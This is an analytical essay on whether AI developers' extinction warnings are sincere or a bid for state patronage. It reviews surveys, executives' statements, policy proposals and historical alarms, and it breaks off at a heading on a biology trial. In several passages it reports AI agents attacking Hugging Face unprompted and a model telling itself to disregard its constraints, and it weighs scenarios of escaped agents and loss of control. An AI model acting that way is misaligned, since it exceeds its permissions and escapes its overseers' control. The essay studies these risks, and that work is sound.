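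The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the questions. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, so the 56-year gap is a good reason to treat the same respondents' extinction estimates as rough.

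Researchers' answers to other questions are less alarming. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry, behind malicious use at 11 per cent and misinformation at 9. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can see a one-in-ten chance of disaster in the long run and still worry more about fraud this year. AI Impacts found a similar order of concern, with 83 per cent of its respondents saying that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. They were also split on the pace of progress over the next five years, with 34 per cent wanting it faster and 34 per cent wanting it slower.

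Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn the public about its dangers. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left to speak freely. LeCun isn't worried, and Alexander points out that he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Evidently, people with a financial interest in AI may dismiss the danger as well as warn of it.

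### What the founders said before they had companies

Alexander's evidence on this point is stronger because the statements have dates. He shows a 62-page debate about strategy from 27 October 2013 in which Amodei, then working outside the technology industry, argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who feared superintelligence. OpenAI began in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon" with AI. Alexander says Musk had no business ventures in AI at the time. That isn't quite right, because Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, but he had no AI product to sell.

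In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote a post calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That can't have been publicity for the company. In the same post, he wanted governments to regulate the technology and hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He mentioned SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium, as a precedent for classifying dangerous knowledge that private firms develop. So before OpenAI existed, he was already describing AI as something that states might classify and that the right people should reach first. The post is good evidence that he meant what he said. It also shows that someone who was worried could naturally make the link between catastrophe and strategic importance that critics treat as a sales technique.

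Altman didn't keep up the warning. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts his 2015 post with his testimony to Congress in May 2023. In the testimony he listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and other concerns but, according to the page, didn't mention the threat to human existence, although he signed the extinction statement later that month. The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist who covers AI and capitalism, traces the change into 2024. In November 2023 Altman said he expected "the best world ever", and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. A month later Amodei published a long essay on how good AI could be, partly to shake off his reputation as a "doomer". The journalist thinks that both men had come under pressure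 from investors, lawyers and regulators as their companies grew.

If warnings of extinction helped to sell AI to the state, it was strange to leave them out when speaking to Congress. But a reader of the newsletter suggested that Altman had used the fear to win funding and support, then played it down once that became more profitable. The journalist largely agreed that some people had exploited the fear, though he guessed that Altman had believed his own warning in 2015.

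### People who left

People who give up money to warn the public are harder to accuse of salesmanship. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise in writing not to criticise it, although he believed this could cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, so he seems to have risked the money rather than lost it. Alexander, who wrote the forecast *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, says that Kokotajlo now puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80 per cent. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research non-profit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

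Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he resigned that month. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he complained both companies were playing down the potential power of their systems. Zuesse (2026), in *How could AI produce catastrophe, and what can prevent that?*, reposted a CNN transcript in which the interviewer read out more of Coxon's posts. "This is not a marketing stunt," he had written. He said executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. An unnamed employee of a leading company, possibly the one Coxon left, had also told the Obsolete journalist that the concern was usually genuine. Private remarks are better evidence of belief than speeches, but in both cases someone who already thought the danger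 serious relayed them to the public.

The resignations show that the people who left were sincere, but they are weaker evidence about the people who stayed. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, argues in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that doomsday stories tempt the companies because they help to recruit "certain types of folks". If he is right, the companies would employ many sincere believers partly because the warnings attracted them.

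### Would such a plot make sense?

The Obsolete Newsletter gives some support to Alexander's claim that the plot would be foolish. In December 2024 it reviewed public statements by the chiefs of the largest technology companies, on the reasoning that they would be spreading talk of extinction if it served the industry. Musk was the only one who said that AI might end humanity. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Zuckerberg's case is the most telling because it concerns what he thought in private. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI.

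Most of these companies had other products to sell, so they had less to gain than OpenAI or Anthropic from claiming that AI would be more important than any other technology. The contrast has also faded. In November 2026 Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had announced that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it. This could mean either that Meta had learned how useful such warnings were or that its people had seen the same evidence as everyone else.

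Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, split the accusation that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. For each effect they asked whether it existed, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

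Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's total, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings had caused this and thought ChatGPT a simpler explanation. They accepted that executives were prominent in policy debates, but pointed out that academics, politicians and campaigners had also signed the extinction statement, and that tobacco and energy executives had dominated their own debates by playing risks down. They also thought it would be risky for a company to frighten people on purpose, because frightened officials might regulate it sooner. As for legislation, Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk and signed others about deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the accusation was largely unsupported.

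They are right to ask for evidence of cause, and that demand applies equally to critics who infer that warnings won defence contracts. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training, but the argument doesn't depend on his affiliation. Its weakness is its treatment of governments. They discuss a *Nature* editorial which said that doomsday talk fuels a race among nations. They reply that people can warn about AI and biological weapons, for example, without describing an all-powerful machine that nations must build at all costs. That may be true of what the speakers say, but it isn't evidence of what officials conclude from the warnings.

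### Whether motives matter to the danger

Soares and Yudkowsky think that arguing about executives is a poor way to learn about AI. On their website they write that whether the danger is real doesn't depend on whether discussing it is profitable. To find out, they say, people should ask whether anyone can make an AI that stays friendly after it surpasses human intelligence. They are unlikely to be shielding the executives, since they accuse them of saying one thing in blog posts and another to Congress. They also say that, before OpenAI existed, they told Altman and Musk that founding it seemed foolish.

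This is logically correct, since a speaker's honesty doesn't determine whether a claim is true, but it is less useful to people who can't judge the technical arguments. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* points out that most people can't assess the most advanced models and have to trust those who build them. When someone's word is the main evidence, the listener has good reason to ask what that person stands to gain. Soares and Yudkowsky concede that people can learn "a little" from executives' motives about how far to trust them.

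### Can anyone test the claim?

Heidy Khlaaf objects that extinction claims cannot be tested. In a September 2026 CNN story, reprinted as Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she said that science requires falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". A falsifiable claim is one that evidence could prove wrong. CNN's reporter compared the warnings with Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years, where anyone can ask whether his company has a vehicle that would go there. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a "chain of physical evidence" before governments make policy. He noted that blueprints for chemical weapons are on the internet, yet the weapons remain rare because laws and police control the supplies.

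Some replies in the CNN story illustrate the problem. Soares said the worry was an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was asked whether he doubted that the current path leads to superintelligence. He said it would happen unless people took deliberate steps to stop it. A theory that allows for any method and admits no doubt is hard to refute. Coxon himself acknowledged that it's "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Mint's opinion column *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* applies the word "unfalsifiable" to Anthropic's reason for building superintelligence, which is that slowing down might let less cautious companies catch up.

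A better answer to Khlaaf starts with an earlier extinction claim. In 1942 scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could set off a nuclear reaction that would burn through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it couldn't, and the first test went ahead in 1945. They could refute the claim without risking the experiment because they had a physical theory to calculate with.

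No comparable theory exists for AI. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. In the warnings, this is the usual route to superintelligence. His point is equally a reason to doubt confident alarm and confident dismissal.

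People can test the assumptions on which the warnings depend, and some warnings come with dates. On 12 September 2026 Amodei raised the possibility that, six months to a year later, cooperating AI agents might seize a large part of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. That would be between March and September 2027. He called it a possibility, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't happen. But if he gave a series of such warnings and none of the events happened, people should trust his next one less.

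The broader argument about superintelligence needs several things to happen first, and people can look for each of them.

| Assumption | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Progress accelerates sharply as AI does more of the work, or a system builds its own successor | AI does most of the work and progress continues at about the old rate |
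| More capable systems still act against instructions | Breaches become more frequent or better hidden as abilities grow | Breaches become rare as abilities grow, even when systems don't know that anyone is watching |
| Systems can act in the physical world without willing human help | An AI runs a laboratory or factory from ordering materials to finished product | AI keeps stalling on suppliers, equipment and skilled manual work |
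| People can't regain control | Operators repeatedly fail to shut down escaped agents | Operators find and stop escaped agents quickly |

There is some evidence on the pace of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers in 64 per cent of a set of AI research decisions, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the model had made them about four times as productive, which is probably too high, according to the paper. OpenAI said the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

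These measures show that the companies use AI heavily in research, but heavy use doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. In August 2025 experts and skilled forecasters gave only an 8 to 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since given a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, expects bottlenecks that will take years to clear. Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from the companies that critics accuse of advertising, so independent measurements of the same things would be stronger evidence.

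The summer's attack by OpenAI's agents supports the assumption about disobedience, as does OpenAI's disclosure, in the week of the CNN story, that an unreleased model had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints". There is much less evidence for the physical assumption. Larsen suggested that an AI could trick a person into making a virus, but Xing replied that the sequence, temperature and order of steps all have to be right, and that drug design would be easy if they didn't.

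Defenders can also point to the sceptics' record. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses Pinker, a psychologist who doubts the danger, of finding further improvement implausible at each stage since GPT-2 in 2019. If that's a fair summary, Pinker was wrong several times about whether AI would keep improving. Those errors wouldn't show that improved AI will escape control, but a sceptic who makes no predictions about that is no easier to refute than Soares.

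### What the reply leaves unanswered

The reply works best against the accusations about investors and regulatory capture. If hundreds of academics share a fear, the companies didn't invent it to raise their share price. Any concern Amodei expressed in 2013 can't have been meant to burden smaller competitors with rules, because he had none.

Sincere warnings can also attract state patronage. Suppose an official hears the warning from Hinton, who has no company, and believes it. She then needs to know what the newest models can do, and only the developers can tell her in detail. Independent experts may therefore make the developers look more indispensable. Coxon's resignation may have helped convince governments that Anthropic has something extraordinary, though he presumably did not want that.

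Someone can also give a warning sincerely at first and later use it to argue for something else. In 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, he feared an arms race between AI companies. He hired Page Hedley, a public-interest lawyer, who proposed that the companies might form a coalition and work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win. By January 2025 Amodei was arguing for keeping America ahead, in the newspaper article that Khlaaf and Myers West cite. He may have feared a reckless race both times, and China's progress gave him reasons to change his mind about the remedy. But a coalition under international supervision offers Washington much less than a plan to stay ahead, and his sincerity about the danger doesn't explain why he changed plans.

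Alexander's claim that a plot would be stupid is also weaker here. The export order against Anthropic suggests that frightening a government can be bad for business, but executives sometimes make bad plans. What developers tell officials in private would be better evidence, especially if they describe the same danger differently to regulators and to military buyers.

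## The case for bringing in the state because the danger is real

Some people tell both officials and the public that AI could kill a great many people and that the United States must therefore have the best AI. They argue openly that the danger makes AI strategically decisive, so readers don't have to infer a sales pitch from their warnings. They disagree about what the state should do. It can be a developer's customer, its protector against spies and foreign rivals, its owner, or a regulator that sets conditions and can stop the work. These roles conflict, because a regulator may hesitate to shut down a company that supplies the army, and an owner loses money by shutting down its own company.

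### A state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems much smarter than people until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series that quickly made him famous outside AI safety circles. He argues that AI advanced from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a clever high-school student between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that another jump of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In his view, automated researchers could then compress years of progress into months and produce superintelligence, which would give whoever had it a decisive economic and military advantage.

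Aschenbrenner argues that if the technology matters that much, China will try to steal it, and the companies can't stop a determined state. He also thinks startups are the wrong bodies to manage a system that nobody yet knows how to control. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him calling superintelligence "the United States' most important national defense project". He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, possibly a joint venture in which the companies would work for the state as aircraft makers do. He treats the fear of losing control as a reason to get ahead, because a comfortable lead over China would give the project time to slow down when control became difficult.

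Critics have attacked several of these steps. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) objects that the forecast of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that Aschenbrenner says he would almost never want heavy government involvement in industry, then calls for what Dubach describes as the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence is his exception. He also stood to gain from being believed, though not from the Pentagon. He went on to run a hedge fund, which Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion, and people who persuade investors that AI will transform the world can profit from the shares they hold.

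His warning about espionage is harder to check. In June 2024 he said that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but the public can't tell whether he was right, because successful espionage stays secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) went further, claiming that "all of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated". If that is true, it weakens the case for simply racing China as much as it strengthens the case for a state project, because money spent on faster research in a compromised laboratory would speed up China too.

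In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations and put AGI at the top, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The executive branch could sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the work priority for scarce supplies. The Army ran the original Manhattan Project, but the commission proposed something closer to a very large procurement budget. Frontier developers would receive the patronage that critics say their warnings are meant to win.

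The commission's argument was mainly about rivalry. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that countries that move first during rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for a militarised race "threadbare". Three months later, Axios (2025) described a broad appetite in both parties to beat China, while neither Congress nor the new administration planned much regulation.

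### Deterrence in place of a project

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They agreed that superintelligence would be decisive and dangerous, and for that reason opposed an American Manhattan Project to build it. They said the project's advocates assume that China would do nothing while the United States built a weapon of permanent dominance. They thought China would be more likely to sabotage the project. China's leaders would also have reason to fear that the United States would lose control of what it made, which could kill people in China as well.

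The three expected a standoff that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. It works as follows:

1. Each great power watches the others for a bid to dominate through AI.
2. A state that detects such a bid can disrupt it, beginning with spying and covert interference and going on to cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres.
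3. Because every state expects this, none makes the bid.

They paired deterrence with keeping chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They also wanted to strengthen competitiveness, partly by building chip factories at home so that a war over Taiwan couldn't cut off supply, and they asked for legal frameworks to govern AI agents.

The scheme depends on each side seeing the dangerous step in time. Satellites can spot missile silos, but a faster training method might be known only to a few researchers. If AI systems improve themselves quickly, a rival may have little time to notice and act. A false report could also start a conflict over an ordinary data centre. Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed ways to make the standoff more stable, such as clear understandings about escalation and placing data centres away from cities. They could also reply that they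 were describing a situation states will face anyway.

This plan would still bring in a great deal of state power, and Wang's company sold to the Pentagon. But the plan shows that somebody can accept the claims of danger and decisive power and still reject the large development programme that a developer might hope for. The amount of patronage also depends on a judgement about how rivals will react.

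### What two developers asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited comments for its AI Action Plan. Anthropic replied on 6 March and OpenAI a week later. The letters show what each company chose to tell officials when it could ask for almost anything.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | China overtaking the United States by 2030, and Chinese models that Beijing could order to cause harm | Very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, help with biological weapons, theft of models, chip smuggling |
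| Infrastructure | A sovereign wealth fund, special economic zones for AI, faster building of power lines | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 |
| Foreign policy | Export rules that limit China and spread American AI among allies | Tighter chip controls, with fewer exemptions |
| Government use | Faster approval and purchase of AI tools, including custom models for national security | Wide adoption across the civil service, military and intelligence agencies |
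| Security | A voluntary partnership with the federal government | Links to intelligence agencies, faster clearances, stronger standards for laboratories |
| Rules | Relief from state AI laws, and copyright law that allows training on protected works | Government capacity to test American and foreign models for national-security risks |

Anthropic told the White House that its own newest model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. It also reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about making such weapons even when the wording was plainly malicious. OpenAI focused mostly on a rival's products. It compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and argued that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American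 ones couldn't.

Anthropic's letter comes closer to critics' description, since it reports a dangerous ability and, a few pages later, asks for energy, protection and government business. Yet OpenAI asked for at least as much help while relying far less on warnings of catastrophe. Both companies wanted energy, favourable export policy and more federal purchasing. A company can evidently request these things by frightening officials about China instead of its own models.

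The companies differed most clearly in what they asked the government to inspect. Anthropic wanted stronger government testing, which would let officials check its claims. OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation and wanted protection from state laws in return, but later changed its approach. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026, a day after a White House executive order on AI. The blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework.

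### How Amodei's position changed

Amodei has combined danger and strategic value more explicitly than any other head of a frontier developer. At first his argument was mostly about power. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale quickly and deny adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He thought this might keep democracies dominant permanently, and said it would require close cooperation between AI companies and governments.

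The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that this strategy would damage American national security, whatever one thinks of China, because nobody yet knows how to control the AI that the coalition would be racing to build. Amodei's plan required democracies to win the race and keep control of what they built, and he had said much more about winning than about control.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gave more space to the dangers. He feared that AI would give a disturbed loner the skill of a trained virologist, enabling the people most willing to release a plague to do so. He wanted governments to begin with transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety practices, and to write narrower and stricter rules as evidence accumulated. He worried that heavy rules imposed too early would achieve little and provoke a backlash. According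 to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also saw no reason to boost China's AI industry during the critical years, and wanted civil-liberties laws to restrain democracies' own use of AI.

By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that Mythos had shown AI models to be "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He was advertising the models' strategic value as plainly as the industry's critics could have described it, but he used the sentence to argue for an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a release only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of those four areas, and there would be protection against political favouritism.

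In the same essay, Amodei wants the state to do much more than regulate. He compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The coalition he proposes would tighten chip controls and pool AI-driven cyberdefence, drones, intelligence and classified computing power, some of which companies like his would presumably supply. But he thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of the technology. He wants to ban fully autonomous weapons at home and stop agencies from buying bulk data about citizens, and he cites the East India Company as a warning about firms that acquire the powers of a state.

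In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models: AI was now helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, with government help where competition law gets in the way. He also proposed that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian states. A slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, he argued, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones.

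On 30 November he published a sequel with five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each frontier model, and the government could block its release and also its training or use inside the company.
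- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a much stronger model to develop the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) puts the suggested wait at 60 to 90 days. Amodei said that Anthropic had already taken some such steps voluntarily, including delaying its next model. He wanted federal law to let states go further in most areas, and he wanted companies that comply to still pay for harm they cause.

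In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to scale quickly, and in 2026 he wanted the law to restrain the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He pairs slower progress at home with tighter export controls, a block on Chinese access to data centres abroad and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. These measures would protect Anthropic's lead as well as America's, but the power to block internal training could make the company lose its own lead.

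Some critics think the plan is too weak, and others think it gives the government too much power. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi backs most of the principles but doubts that the reports and audits would constrain companies, because a company determined to game them probably could. He also asks Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that covered everyone, including China. The answer would show how much of his objection to a pause is about China and how much is about the benefits he expects from AI. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks the whole approach is too weak and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, accuses Amodei of a "shockingly simplistic view of international relations" and of handing dangerous power to an aggressive American government.

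### Which state does each of them want?

| | Customer | Protector | Owner | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Funds the work | Military-grade security | In effect, yes | Controls the project from inside |
| US-China commission, 2024 | Long contracts | Priority for supplies | Not clearly | No |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | Some military use | Deterrence and chip controls | No, it would provoke rivals | Rules for AI agents, limits on dangerous capabilities |
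| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Co-investor in infrastructure | Voluntary testing, fewer state laws |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Tests for national-security risks |
| Amodei, late 2026 | Yes, within a coalition | Yes | No | Power to stop release and training |

Almost everyone on the list wants the state to be a protector and a customer. They disagree about whether it should also be an owner or a regulator, roles that take decisions away from the company. A developer's request for protection and contracts is therefore weak evidence that it believes its own warning. A developer that asks for an inspector with the power to stop it is at least asking for what a frightened person would want, though this isn't proof of belief, because strict rules can also burden smaller rivals.

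### Is there a race?

Most of these proposals assume that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He finds little evidence that China's government had organised a race to superintelligence. Its policy had focused on using AI in the economy, and the contest to build AGI had mostly been among Western companies. He worries that the assumption could become self-fulfilling if Chinese leaders respond to American talk of permanent dominance by starting the programme that Americans already believe exists. It could also prevent cooperation that both countries need.

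One reply is that intentions can change faster than export controls or security can, so a government that waits for proof of a Chinese programme may find out too late. Espionage adds to the problem, because a state that can copy the leader's work does not need to announce a race. But this reply supports guarding laboratories, which makes sense whether or not China is racing, much better than it supports building faster, which makes sense only if China is racing and a lead can be kept long enough to be useful. Amodei has moved partway towards Ó hÉigeartaigh's position on cooperation. His 2026 essays call for coordination with China on safety, though he would keep the chip controls while it was negotiated.

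In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that governments in the AI race have accepted three false promises about dropping safety rules, namely that it will produce a lasting lead, speed up innovation and make the country safer. Against the promise of a lasting lead, he notes that the gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A country that weakens its rules to gain a few months may have to live with weak rules for years. He also argues that clear rules can help an industry by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated AI helps propagandists and makers of biological weapons.

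Shared tests may understate an important lead, because models with similar scores can differ greatly on long, difficult work. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could also grow. Aschenbrenner would add that the lead provides time for caution. Abiri can fairly answer that the leading company or country must then use that time, and that competitors give it reasons not to. His argument applies directly to OpenAI's 2025 letter, in which the company asked for relief from state rules while invoking China. It hardly applies to Amodei's proposals of late 2026, which combine strict rules with protection from China. The difficulty for Amodei is that Washington might adopt the protection without the rules.

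### Two alarms that won money

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilárd had helped him write. It warned that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. It asked for regular contact between the government and the physicists, a supply of uranium ore, and help finding money for experiments. A cynic could have called the letter self-serving, since Szilárd wanted to do those experiments himself and had patented the chain reaction five years earlier.

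Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided $6,000. In 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists, reported that a bomb was feasible, and the American government then committed to a full programme, which cost about $2 billion by 1945. The letter was sincere, and the physics was right. The fear that Germany would build a bomb first turned out to be wrong, since the German programme never came close, but the Allies didn't establish that until late 1944, and the project continued afterwards. By then Einstein and Szilárd had little say. The Army had refused Einstein a security clearance in 1940, and in July 1945 Szilárd organised an unsuccessful petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender.

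Alarm over a "missile gap" began after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. A panel appointed by President Eisenhower warned of American vulnerability, and in 1958 intelligence analysts thought the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The analysts based this estimate on what Soviet factories could build, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting. Senator Stuart Symington also warned of the gap. One of his sources was his former assistant Thomas Lanphier, who had become a vice-president of Convair, which made America's Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign.

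Satellite photographs showed that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The alarm about a Soviet lead was false, but many of the people who raised it had believed it. Eisenhower and Kennedy both spent more on missiles while the alarm lasted, and the Kennedy administration kept expanding the force after learning that the United States was ahead. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

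Szilárd had an interest in his warning and was right about the bomb. Convair had an interest in its warning and was wrong. State money followed in both cases, so the money by itself says little about whether an alarm is true. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this exact:

odds that the warning is true, given that the state pays = earlier odds × (chance that the state pays for a true warning ÷ chance that it pays for a false one)

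Suppose, for illustration, that a government funds 60 per cent of true warnings about a powerful rival and 50 per cent of false ones. Someone who thought a warning had a 50 per cent chance of being true should raise that to about 55 per cent on learning that the government funded it. Funding is better evidence of what officials believed or found useful than of whether the warning was true.

Government action is better evidence that a danger is real when officials check the warning first. Roosevelt's government risked $6,000 on the word of eminent physicists and committed itself to a bomb only after other scientists had examined whether one could work. During the missile gap, the United States spent large sums when its evidence was mostly guesses about Soviet factories, and it kept building missiles after better evidence arrived. For an AI warning, the equivalent check is an outside test of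 the model that the developer wants to sell.

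## Whether the biological and cyber claims are true

Outsiders have tested frontier models in both biology and cyber offence, and their results support the developers' warnings much better in cyber, partly because cyber offence is easier to test. A tester can have a model attack a copy of a company's network and count how many steps of the break-in it completes. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model would help a beginner make a plague, so researchers use harmless stand-ins and disagree about how closely they resemble the real thing.

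### What the developers said about biology

The large developers' safety policies define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covers a model that gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. In July 2025 OpenAI applied this rating to ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse websites and carry out tasks by itself. The company said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a beginner such help. Two months earlier Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards for much the same reason. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says several companies released models with added safeguards in 2025 after their tests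 could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

"Could not rule out" is a modest claim. A short or badly designed test can't rule out much, so such a result mostly reflects what the company doesn't know. But demanding proof before taking precautions would be strange when the harm might be a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Officials may get stuck with measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

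Anthropic's later claims were firmer. In 2026 it judged that its own strongest models had reached its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, though not its separate threshold for help with novel ones. In his January essay, Amodei imagined a disturbed loner with the skill of a trained virologist. The claim that AI could give an untrained person such skill is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can recruit people without training and see what they manage with its help.

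### A trial with 153 beginners

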